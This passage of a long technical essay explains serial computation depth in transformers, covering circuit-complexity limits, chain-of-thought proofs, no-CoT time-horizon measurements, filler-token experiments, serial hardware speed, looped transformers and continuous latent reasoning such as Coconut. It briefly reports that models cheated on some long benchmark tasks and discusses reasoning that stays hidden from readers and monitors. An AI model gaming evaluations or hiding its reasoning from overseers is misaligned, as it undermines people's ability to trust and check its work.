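Here L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the number of tokens, with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 61 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,246. This formula allows more complicated basic operations than the method used for Gemma, so it gives lower figures. Doubling the length of the vectors roughly quadruples the work in each layer but adds only four steps to the layer's depth. Developers have therefore been able to make models far larger without making a single pass much deeper.

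Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in models with published designs, and that none of these models that reason in words is deeper than 17,000 steps. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of the company's leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the large gains since then cannot come mainly from deeper passes.

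### What fits into a fixed depth

Complexity theorists study a similar restriction in circuits. AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, no matter how long the input is. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input's length, and each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot decide whether a long row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

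The class TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which switch on when at least half of their inputs are on. These gates make counting easy. One set of gates checks in parallel whether the row has at least one 1, at least two, and so on, and the next layers combine the results to determine whether the number of 1s is odd.

A transformer resembles these circuits because a single attention stage can combine information from every earlier token and the number of layers doesn't depend on the input's length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit, AC⁰, for models that store every number with a fixed number of digits and round after each addition, as real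 hardware does. Such a model can't reliably tell whether a long enough row of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC, the class of problems that parallelise well. If NC differs from P, as most researchers believe, then no single pass can solve a P-complete problem, such as predicting Rule 110, for inputs of every length.

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't give the input length at which a particular model starts to fail. A model with thousands of serial steps in each pass may handle every case people are likely to ask about, and it can also memorise common cases.

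### How writing adds steps

Within a pass, information moves only upward through the layers, so the first layer can't use what the last layer computes. Writing out a token removes this restriction, because the token joins the input and the model runs the longer text through all its layers to choose the next one. T tokens of reasoning therefore add T passes, and the longest chain of layers grows from L to about T × L. However, a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys only about 17 bits at most, although later tokens can also draw on the vectors that the lower layers computed for earlier ones.

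Li and colleagues prove how much writing out intermediate steps helps by having the model work through a circuit one gate at a time. Suppose a circuit has inputs A and B, a NOT gate that reverses A, and an AND gate that combines the result with B. The model writes the NOT gate's output as its first token. On the next pass, it looks up that token and B, then writes the AND gate's output. A circuit with T gates takes T tokens, however deep it is, and the transformer needs only a small, fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal use a similar construction in which each token records one step of a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer.

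The power of a transformer then depends on how the number of written steps grows with n, the length of the input:

| Written steps | Li and colleagues | Merrill and Sabharwal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in AC⁰ | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only AC⁰ | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| About n | All regular languages | All regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
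| A power of n | Every problem that circuits of reasonable size can solve | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked.

A chain of log n steps adds little because a parallel machine can try every possible chain at once. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and each written token is a 0 or a 1. There are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens, so the machine can check them all and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from those before it. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible chains of 1,024 tokens, which is too many to check this way. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific reasoning problem for which a chain of only log n steps would help.

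Both sets of proofs use simplified transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling the vectors, while Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length. The proofs show that suitable parameter settings exist, but not that training would find them. Long chains may also be impractical. At 100 tokens a second, with an input of n = 1,000 tokens, a chain of n² steps takes almost three hours and a chain of n³ steps takes about four months.

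### Five cups and a chain of squarings

To test whether training finds such solutions, Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. The first was adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7. The second was combining a series of permutations of five objects, which is like following five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them. The third was repeated squaring, as in Rivest's time-lock puzzle but with numbers below 1,000. The fourth was computing the output of a circuit.

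One group of models learned to give only the answer, and a second learned to write out the intermediate results first. The second group's training examples contained more information, which gave it an unfair advantage. Li and colleagues therefore trained a third group to predict the same intermediate results at earlier positions in the input, but this group could not write them down and use them in later passes.

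On the cups task, models that did not write out steps usually scored about 20%, no better than guessing one position out of five. Even shallow models solved the task when they wrote out their steps. Writing steps also let a single-layer model learn repeated squaring. Addition served as a comparison because it parallelises easily. Shallow models that had seen the intermediate results in training did well on it at moderate lengths without writing anything, although written steps still helped with long inputs. The models that wrote out steps had the same information as those that only saw the intermediate results in training, so most of the difference on the harder tasks must come from being able to use one result in the next pass.

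Two of these tasks are less serial than they look. Two rearrangements of the cups in a row amount to a single one, so helpers could combine them in pairs instead of following the cups one rearrangement at a time. That reduces 1,024 rearrangements to ten rounds, which puts the task in NC. A transformer fails at it in one pass because the number of rounds grows with the input and eventually becomes too large, not because the task is inherently serial. In the squaring task, Li and colleagues divided by a prime number p that the model could see. Anyone who knows p can shorten the chain by reducing the exponent modulo p − 1, and Rivest could similarly shorten his own puzzle. The models without written steps evidently didn't learn this shortcut. A model can therefore need a long chain because of the methods it has learned as well as the problem itself.

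### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues generalize these results into the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which is that progress on many important problems in machine learning, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They conjecture that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata such as Rule 110, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

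Liu and colleagues base their argument about moving bodies on a 1982 design for a computer made of billiard balls. The balls bounce off walls and one another so that their paths carry out the steps of a program. A method that could always jump ahead to the balls' final positions could therefore jump to the end of any program. They think this may help explain why AI-generated videos often break the laws of physics. When a ball rolls out of view, a model that hasn't kept track of it has to replay all the collisions since it was last visible, and one pass may be too shallow for that.

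The theory covers only worst cases and exact answers, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A billiard-ball computer needs its balls set up with extreme precision, and hardly anything people film resembles one. Mathematical questions can also describe a long computation, but most of the questions people ask don't. The hypothesis is more convincing as a warning that some cases will always need long chains than as a description of a typical task. Experiments can measure how often models need such chains in practice.

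### Answering without writing anything

One way to measure how much written reasoning helps is to compare a model's performance with and without it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy problems from mathematics competitions. The model solved 45% when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it could first write up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

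One problem in the 45% is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3, or 105. Opus 4.5 solved this without writing out any reasoning, as it did about half of the problems that would take a good high-school competitor three or four minutes.

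In 2026, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended this work to 43 sets of tasks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other subjects. Their paper, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), estimated a time horizon for each of 14 models released since 2019. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled every 373 days. Both estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 50 seconds to about an hour for GPT-5.5's horizon and 167 to 691 days for the doubling time.

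Horizons have grown faster for models that can write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues compare their result with a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks, and find that the two trends diverged after GPT-4. METR introduced the measure, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR's current estimate for the period since 2023 is about 129 days, and Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the horizon for cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models appeared. Over two years, a horizon grows about fourfold if it doubles every 373 days and about fiftyfold if it doubles every 129 days.

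Written reasoning can't explain all of this difference. The models in METR's tests also run programs and see the results, and the tasks differ. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model had cheated. Even so, the separation after GPT-4 is what one would expect if most of the recent gains came from longer chains of reasoning rather than better single passes.

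Ward and colleagues also measured a problem's difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that an older model, OpenAI's o3-mini, needed to solve it. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve about half of the problems for which o3-mini needed 1,500 tokens. It did in one pass what took o3-mini about 1,500 passes, so most of the older model's written steps were not serial steps that the problem required. On these tasks the model also matches people while using far fewer serial steps than their brains have time for. In three minutes, a person's neurons can fire in a sequence of 36,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each, while a model with 100 layers takes about 600 steps in a pass, counting six per layer as for the chess network.

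### A chain of questions about the Danube

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do much more in one pass. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying Astra seems to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses 37 of the earlier sets of tasks and puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra solved at least 98% of the tasks in ten of the sets, which left too few hard tasks for a good estimate. The researchers therefore added ten hypothetical sets of tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19, so the result depends heavily on the assumption.

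The scores themselves don't have this problem:

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Visual patterns (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number grids with sums) | 3% | 15% |

Astra improved least on some of the number puzzles, in which filling one square may depend on having filled several others.

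Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* tests the length of the chain more directly, by adding links to a question one at a time. In the basic question, the model has to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, then give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time without writing out any reasoning. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70%. It was 62% when the question replaced the Danube with the longest river flowing through Ulm, and 20% when it also replaced Ulm with Albert Einstein's birthplace. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered the basic question correctly 30% of the time and got almost nothing right once the question had more links.

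Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the last link should add hardly any difficulty. The drop from 62% to 20% seems to occur because the chain has become too long for one pass. Subramani estimates the limit at four or five links for Astra and two or three for Sol, but tried only 24 questions, most of them 20 times on each model. Someone who knew all the facts would probably need less than two minutes to answer, much less than Astra's estimated horizon. A horizon averaged over many kinds of task can therefore hide a low limit on serial tasks.

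Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly why Astra improved so much. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once, and OpenAI says it limited how much the model loops. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model more chances to look up a fact and then use it to look up another.

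### Extra tokens without extra depth

Greenblatt also tried giving Opus 4.5 more parallel computation with almost no extra serial depth. Greenblatt put filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, after the problem and still required the model to answer immediately. The model can use the vectors computed at the filler tokens as extra working space. But the filler is the same whatever the model computes, so it can't carry results from the last layer back to the first.

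Adding a count to 300 raised accuracy from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem five times or adding 300 words of meaningless Latin had the same effect, and counting to 3,000 brought no further gain. Written reasoning raised the score by about 45 points and filler by six, which suggests that the extra sequential steps mattered much more than the extra computation. The comparison is imperfect because developers train models to use written reasoning well and probably don't train them to use filler. Written reasoning also records definite intermediate results, so the model doesn't have to keep several possibilities open.

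Newer models gain more from filler. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on competition problems from 77% to about 90%. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, filler raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 46% to 60% on questions with two links and from 18% to 34% on questions with three. Filler adds no depth, so the model must have been using its depth less than fully without filler. But filler also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on arithmetic from 53% to 32%.

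### One long chain or many short ones

A developer with a fixed computing budget can let a model reason once at length, or have it make many shorter attempts and choose among them. The better choice depends on the problem. Suppose the task is to square a number 1,000 times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and the model knows no shortcut. One chain of 1,000 steps reaches the answer. Ten chains of 100 steps use the same total number of steps, but each stops a tenth of the way through, so the model has to guess the rest. If the problem instead needs a clever idea that each attempt has a 10% chance of finding, 50 attempts have a more than 99% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The model must then recognise the right answer, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and harder for an essay.

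The theorem about short chains supports the first case. A transformer of the kind Li and colleagues studied can solve only problems in AC⁰ if it writes only about log n steps. Running many such chains at once and taking a majority vote on their answers adds a majority gate, but the whole procedure stays within TC⁰. So if NC differs from P, no reasonable number of these short chains can replace a long one on every case of an inherently serial problem.

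But a single mistake can spoil a long chain. Repeating the whole series of squarings several times would help, because correct attempts all end in the same remainder and incorrect ones will rarely agree with each other. On questions that need an idea, a model that starts with the wrong one may spend the rest of its chain improving the wrong solution, and starting over would be more useful.

Longer reasoning could worsen answers to easy questions. Suppose a model is asked how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and the prompt also includes the price of the apple. A model that answers immediately will probably answer two, while one that keeps reasoning might try to use the price.

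Long chains of reasoning have a large advantage when each step needs the result of the previous one and the model makes few mistakes. On other problems, several independent attempts may be a better use of the same computation.

### How fast the steps are

DeepSeek-V3, a model with a published design, has 61 layers. At 100 tokens a second, a common speed for large models, it runs through 6,100 layers a second. The brain's hundred steps in half a second amount to 200 a second, so the model is about 30 times as fast if one layer counts as one step, and about 180 times as fast if it counts as six. Both figures are far below the factor of ten million that Bostrom got by comparing neurons with processor cycles, because each layer takes about 160 microseconds, long enough for a 2-gigahertz processor to complete some 330,000 cycles.

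At this rate, 12,000 tokens of reasoning take two minutes and pass through 732,000 layers. Neurons can fire one after another in a chain of 720,000 steps in an hour. If Opus 4.5 has about as many layers, and one layer counts as one step, then even its longest chains on Greenblatt's problems had only about as many steps as an hour of human thought. The difference between 45% and 90.6% came from the steps themselves, which a much slower machine could also have taken.

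Much of the delay comes from reading memory. To produce a token, the hardware has to read every parameter that the model uses for it. For a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, that is 70 gigabytes per token. A chip that reads 8 terabytes a second, as Nvidia's B200 does, takes almost 9 milliseconds, which limits each chain of reasoning to about 114 tokens a second. Most of the chip's arithmetic units are idle during that time. A company can use them by serving many users with each reading of the parameters, but this produces more chains at once without speeding up any of them.

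Dividing the parameters among several chips shortens the reading, but the chips must then exchange results, typically twice in each layer. Suppose the model has 80 layers and an exchange takes 5 microseconds. The exchanges then take 0.8 milliseconds per token, and

- one chip produces about 114 tokens a second
- eight chips produce about 530
- any number of chips produces fewer than 1,250

This is Amdahl's law again, with communication as the part of the job that more hardware can't shorten.

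Clock speeds have risen too slowly to help much. Intel was selling a 3.8-gigahertz processor in 2004, and the fastest desktop chips since then have reached only about 6 gigahertz. Until the mid-2000s, engineers could lower the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, so a faster chip didn't have to run hotter. They can no longer lower it much, and have used the extra transistors mainly to do more work in parallel.

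The transformer became popular partly because it suits such chips. Earlier language models, called recurrent networks, read a text one token at a time, so training on 8,000 tokens took at least 8,000 steps in a row. A transformer in training already has the whole text and can process all 8,000 positions together in one pass. It has to go token by token only when it writes. As Liu and colleagues note, Merrill and Sabharwal use the term "parallelism tradeoff" for the hypothesis that any model that parallelises this well must fail at inherently serial problems when it answers in one pass.

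Software can recover some of the lost speed. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those it would have written itself. This often doubles or triples the speed, because many tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, are easy enough for the small model to predict.

Liu and colleagues argue that progress also depends on faster sequential hardware, and cite Cerebras's chips as an example. Each chip takes up a whole silicon wafer and keeps the model's parameters in its own on-chip memory. It can read that memory more than 2,000 times as fast as a B200 reads its memory. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small programming model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on this hardware. The same month the start-up Taalas announced a chip with the parameters of one model, Llama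 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. This chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second. The model has 32 layers, so the chip computes about 544,000 layers a second, or 2,700 times the rate of neurons.

At that speed, the model would take less than a week to pass through 300 billion layers, the number of neural steps in a waking lifetime. DeepSeek-V3 at 100 tokens a second would need about a year and a half. But the Taalas chip can run only the model built into it, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that makes frequent mistakes in long chains of reasoning.

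## Models that reason without words

When a language model writes out its reasoning, each pass through its layers ends by reducing a vector, which may contain thousands of numbers, to a single token. Researchers have developed two ways to keep working on the vector instead. A looped transformer runs its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. A model with a continuous chain of thought feeds the vector back in as input, where a token would normally go.

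### One token from a looped transformer

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a looped language model that has only eight layers. To produce a token, the model goes through these steps:

1. The first two layers turn the text into vectors, which the model keeps.
2. The model creates a second set of vectors, called the state, and fills it with random numbers.
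3. It combines the state with the vectors from step 1 and runs the result through the four middle layers, which gives a new state.
4. It repeats step 3 as many times as the user has chosen.
5. The last two layers turn the final state into a probability for each possible next token.

With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers.

The model needs the vectors from step 1 on every loop, much as calculating a square root by repeated improvement requires the original number in every round. To find the square root of 10, one can start with a guess of 3, divide 10 by it, and average the guess and the result. This gives 3.167, and repeating the steps with 3.167 as the guess gives 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places. Each round applies the same rule and uses the 10. The starting guess hardly matters, and Geiping and colleagues similarly start from random numbers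 so that the model learns to reach the same answer from any starting point.

### One continuous thought

The best-known continuous chain of thought is Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. A marker after the question switches the model from producing words to producing vectors. The model runs the question through its layers and places the last vector at the next position in its input, as if it were the vector for a word, instead of using it to choose a token. On the next pass, the model processes the question and the new vector, and produces another one. After a set number of these vectors, called continuous thoughts, a second marker switches the model back to words and it writes its answer.

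A continuous thought adds one pass through the layers, just as a written token does, so ten thoughts give the same serial depth as ten tokens. But each thought can carry more information. Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, whose vectors have 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, each vector has 12,288 bits, compared with about 16 for a token from GPT-2's vocabulary. The model can use far fewer than 12,288, because most small differences between vectors have little effect on later layers.

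Unlike a token, a vector can hold a mixture of options. Suppose a model working through a maze gives a left turn a 60% chance of being correct and a right turn 40%. If it writes "left", the next pass starts from that choice. If it instead passes on a continuous thought, which is a vector, it can carry both turns forward with their probabilities.

Hao and colleagues observed this in a puzzle made of statements such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", where the model had to find a chain of statements leading from a character called Alex to the right category. They made the model switch to words after one or two continuous thoughts and measured the probability it assigned to each possible next category. After one thought, the most probable was "lempus", at 33%, so a model that had written down its first choice would have been on the wrong branch. After two, the model assigned 87% to "rorpus", which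 is reached through a different category, "grimpus".

### Finding a path in three thoughts

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove how useful such mixtures can be for finding a path through a graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows. The model receives the arrows, a starting node and two possible destinations, and must pick the destination that is reachable from the start.

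An example graph has seven nodes and the arrows A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→F. The task is to determine whether a path from A leads to F or to G.

| Step | Nodes in the continuous thought | One possible written chain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | A |
| 1 | A, B, C | B |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | D, a dead end |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | back to C |
| 4 | | E |
| 5 | | F |

The continuous thought contains every node reached so far, and each step adds all the nodes one arrow further on. The written chain follows one branch at a time. If it had happened to follow C first, it would have finished in three steps, but in a large graph with many branches it will often take a wrong branch.

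To store a set of nodes in one vector, give each node its own position in a list of seven numbers. The starting thought is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which means A. After one step, the thought is

(1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) / √3

where dividing by the square root of the number of nodes keeps the vector's length at 1. After three steps, the positions for A to F each hold 1/√6, or about 0.41, and the position for G holds 0. The model compares the two destinations and answers F.

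A transformer needs only two layers for this. The first layer copies each arrow's start and end onto a marker for that arrow. In the second, the thought attends to every arrow that starts at a node it already contains, and adds the nodes those arrows point to. Attention always adds some noise, so a small network then removes any node with a tiny weight and makes the remaining weights equal.

This takes about D thoughts, where D is the greatest distance, in arrows, between any two connected nodes. For a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and writes out its steps, the best known method takes on the order of n² tokens on a graph of n nodes. For a graph of 1,000 nodes where D is 10, that means about ten thoughts instead of roughly a million tokens. However, nobody has proved that a written chain needs that many.

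This gain comes from checking all the arrows at once in each thought, not from speed, since a slow machine would need no more thoughts than a fast one. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, a larger graph requires longer vectors, because the vector needs at least one number per node. The problem also isn't inherently serial. The doubling trick from the treasure hunt works here too, if each helper keeps a list of all the nodes within reach. Zhu and colleagues also cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer can solve the problem in one pass if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of n.

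People can do the same search on paper by marking each node as they reach it. They seem unable to follow many branches at once in their heads, as Zheng and Meister noted about chess grandmasters. A mind that could do so would have an ability people lack, but that ability would not come from fast serial processing.

### Where Coconut won and lost

Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with written reasoning on school arithmetic problems (GSM8k) and two sets of logic puzzles. The harder set, ProsQA, includes the puzzle about Alex and others like it, with many misleading branches. The table shows the percentage of problems GPT-2 answered correctly.

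| Task | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Coconut | Pause markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 16.5 | 42.9 | 34.1 | 24.1 |
| ProntoQA | 93.8 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| ProsQA | 76.7 | 77.5 | 97.0 | 96.6 |

Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA and lost by about nine on arithmetic. The last column shows results for a model trained in the same way, but with a fixed pause marker in place of each continuous thought. Like the filler in Greenblatt's experiments, the marker can't carry a result into the next pass. The model still scored 96.6% on ProsQA, so most of the improvement there must have come from the training. GPT-2 has 12 layers and these puzzles need at most six steps, so it may have had enough layers to do the whole search in one pass. On arithmetic, continuous thoughts beat pause markers by ten points, which is better evidence that feeding the vector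 back helps.

The written chains were also at a disadvantage on ProsQA because they contained only correct paths. The model had no examples of backing out of a dead end, and it often invented a link that wasn't in the puzzle. A written chain could have kept every branch open by listing all the nodes reached so far, but it would have needed more tokens.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the ProsQA test with a two-layer transformer, which has much less room to search in one pass. It solved nearly every problem with continuous thoughts, but only about 75% with written reasoning. A 12-layer model with written reasoning solved 83%, and guessing would give 50%. Zhu's team also measured how strongly each thought attended to the arrows. In the first step, arrows from reachable nodes averaged 2.12 and the others 0.04, much as in the proof. By the fourth step the averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while arrows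 on the correct path scored 2.23. The trained model therefore keeps several branches but increasingly favours the promising ones.

It learned this although its training data contained only one correct path per puzzle. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for a simplified two-layer model. During training, this model follows the arrows next to its current nodes more and more strongly, but only up to a limit, so it never favors one branch enough to drop the rest.

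### The same layers, used again

A looped model has more depth than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, used this to find out which tasks need depth and which need parameters. Their first task was adding 32 three-digit numbers. A one-layer model got none of the sums right, a one-layer model looped 12 times got 99.6%, and a model with 12 different layers got 100%.

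They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The largest had 24 layers and a billion parameters. The table compares its average scores with those of a four-layer model, with and without looping.

| Kind of task | 4 layers, run once | 4 layers, run six times | 24 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Questions about a given text | 13.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
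| Arithmetic word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Simple chains of reasoning | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 |

An example of the last kind is "a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b, what is d?" The looped model beat the 24-layer one on these problems, despite having only a sixth as many layers to store. It did much worse on facts, presumably because a model has to keep facts in its parameters and looping adds no parameters.

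These results show that reasoning depends less than memory does on the number of parameters. They can't show that serial depth caused the improvement, because each loop also adds to the total computation. Saunshi and colleagues also found diminishing returns. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth, so each doubling of the number of layers added about the same number of points. If that trend continued, a machine that could run a thousand times as many layers in the same time would gain only about ten such increments. But they tested only 4 to 48 layers, too narrow a range to predict the effect of thousands.

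Geiping and colleagues trained their eight-layer model at a larger scale, with 3.5 billion parameters and 800 billion tokens of text. More loops improved its scores until it was doing as much computation as an ordinary model of 50 billion parameters. Its scores on science questions that needed little reasoning stopped improving after a few loops, while its scores on arithmetic problems kept improving for longer. They had the resources for only one large training run, so it is hard to tell how much these results depend on their choices of data and design.

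### Small networks and hard Sudoku

Looping has produced its most striking scores in very small networks trained on a single kind of puzzle. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced one such network, HRM, which has two parts that update at different rates. The paper also introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a test that includes puzzles Sudoku enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard. HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles.

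The Tiny Recursive Model, from *Less is More* (2025), replaced the two parts with one two-layer network. It keeps a current answer, such as a filled-in grid, and a set of vectors that act as working notes. The network updates the notes, uses them to improve the answer, and repeats. A version without attention solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme. A version with attention, which has 7 million parameters, solved 85.3% of a set of hard mazes. It also scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. The Sudoku training set had only 1,000 puzzles, but the researchers made 1,000 shuffled versions of each.

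Later work has tried to find out which part of these designs matters. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), one analysis found that HRM did about as well with only its faster part, and another traced its ARC scores mainly to the outer loop, in which the model tries to improve its last answer. A plain looped transformer has also reached strong ARC scores. But the Tiny Recursive Model lost 15.5 points on Sudoku-Extreme when its designers merged the answer and the notes. The findings differ on the details, but all these designs depend on repeated refinement, which is serial.

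*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Shiwei Liu, 2026) describes InfiLoop, a 7-million-parameter model with the longest loops so far. It solved 97.9% of Sudoku-Extreme and was still improving after more than 20,000 steps. Serial depth clearly helps here, since the model's parameters stay the same from the first step to the last. But neurons firing one after another every 5 milliseconds would complete 20,000 steps in 100 seconds, and people usually spend far longer than that on a very hard Sudoku. An ordinary program that tries digits and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction can also solve any Sudoku of this size almost instantly.

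### Looping in the models of late 2026

At least one leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now uses looping, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's improvement comes from it. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that running layers again adds hidden computation, but so would adding ordinary layers or using a larger model. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without writing when they predict text better, and also after some changes to their architecture.

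A smaller model that anyone can download provides a clearer test. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model with 26.4 billion parameters that loops through its middle layers three times for each token. The company also released a research version that lets users change the number of loops. Without written reasoning, this version could do tasks that take people about 16 seconds with one loop, and tasks that take them about 37 seconds with three. On a test of serial reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as in its training. Its scores on tests of factual knowledge did not improve, which matches what Saunshi and colleagues found.

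The parameters were the same throughout, so more training or memory can't explain the gain. The extra loops added total computation as well as depth, but Greenblatt's filler experiments suggest that extra computation without extra depth helps much less, so depth probably accounts for a good part of the improvement. The gain is still small compared with what written reasoning adds.

Continuous chains of thought have remained more experimental. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that most methods use only about ten latent tokens, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests Coconut on models of up to 4 billion parameters. Some later methods no longer produce latent thoughts strictly one after another. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes one, LaDiR, that produces a whole block of them together and then refines it over several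 rounds.

### Slow training and drifting vectors

Coconut is slow to train because the model must compute its continuous thoughts one after another. A transformer can process all the steps of a written solution in one pass during training, but a chain of n continuous thoughts takes n + 1 passes in a row. Hao and colleagues used six thoughts on arithmetic, which takes seven passes. A chain as long as the 12,000 tokens that Opus 4.5 could write would take 12,001. At 10 milliseconds per pass, the model would need two minutes for each update to its parameters, and a million updates would take almost four years.

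Faster serial hardware would shorten that time directly. If long continuous chains prove useful, serial speed may determine whether anyone can train them.

Looped models avoid most of this problem because they can process all the positions in a text together, and only the loops must run in order. Geiping and colleagues also saved time and memory by tracing errors back through only the last eight loops. But when people use the model, every loop makes the response slower. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that the usual way of storing intermediate results keeps a separate copy for each loop, so three loops through a block of layers take three times the memory of one.

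Another difficulty is that Coconut has needed written reasoning to learn from. Its training starts with fully written solutions and, at each stage, replaces one more written step with continuous thoughts. When Hao and colleagues skipped these stages, its arithmetic score fell to 14.4%, slightly below that of a model that answered immediately. This dependence on written solutions makes Coconut less likely to have found ways of thinking that people lack.

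Errors are also harder to find and to stop. A written token is one definite word or digit, and choosing it usually removes small inaccuracies in the vector behind it, which remain if the model passes the vector on directly. If a quantity drifts upward by 1% at each step, it reaches 2.7 times its correct value after 100 steps. Zhu and colleagues handle this in their proof by removing small weights after each thought, but a trained model has to learn some way of doing so. Shiwei Liu found that looped models often overwrite correct deductions in later loops and sometimes undo a finished solution. InfiLoop reduces this problem by keeping a running summary of earlier states and learning how much of each update to accept.

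People can look for an error in a written solution by reading it. To interpret a continuous thought, researchers have to estimate which words the vector is closest to. This sometimes works. Hao and colleagues found that the first thought in an arithmetic problem often corresponded to an intermediate result. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to explain its latent reasoning in words, though the explanation could leave out the error.

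### New abilities or cheaper ones

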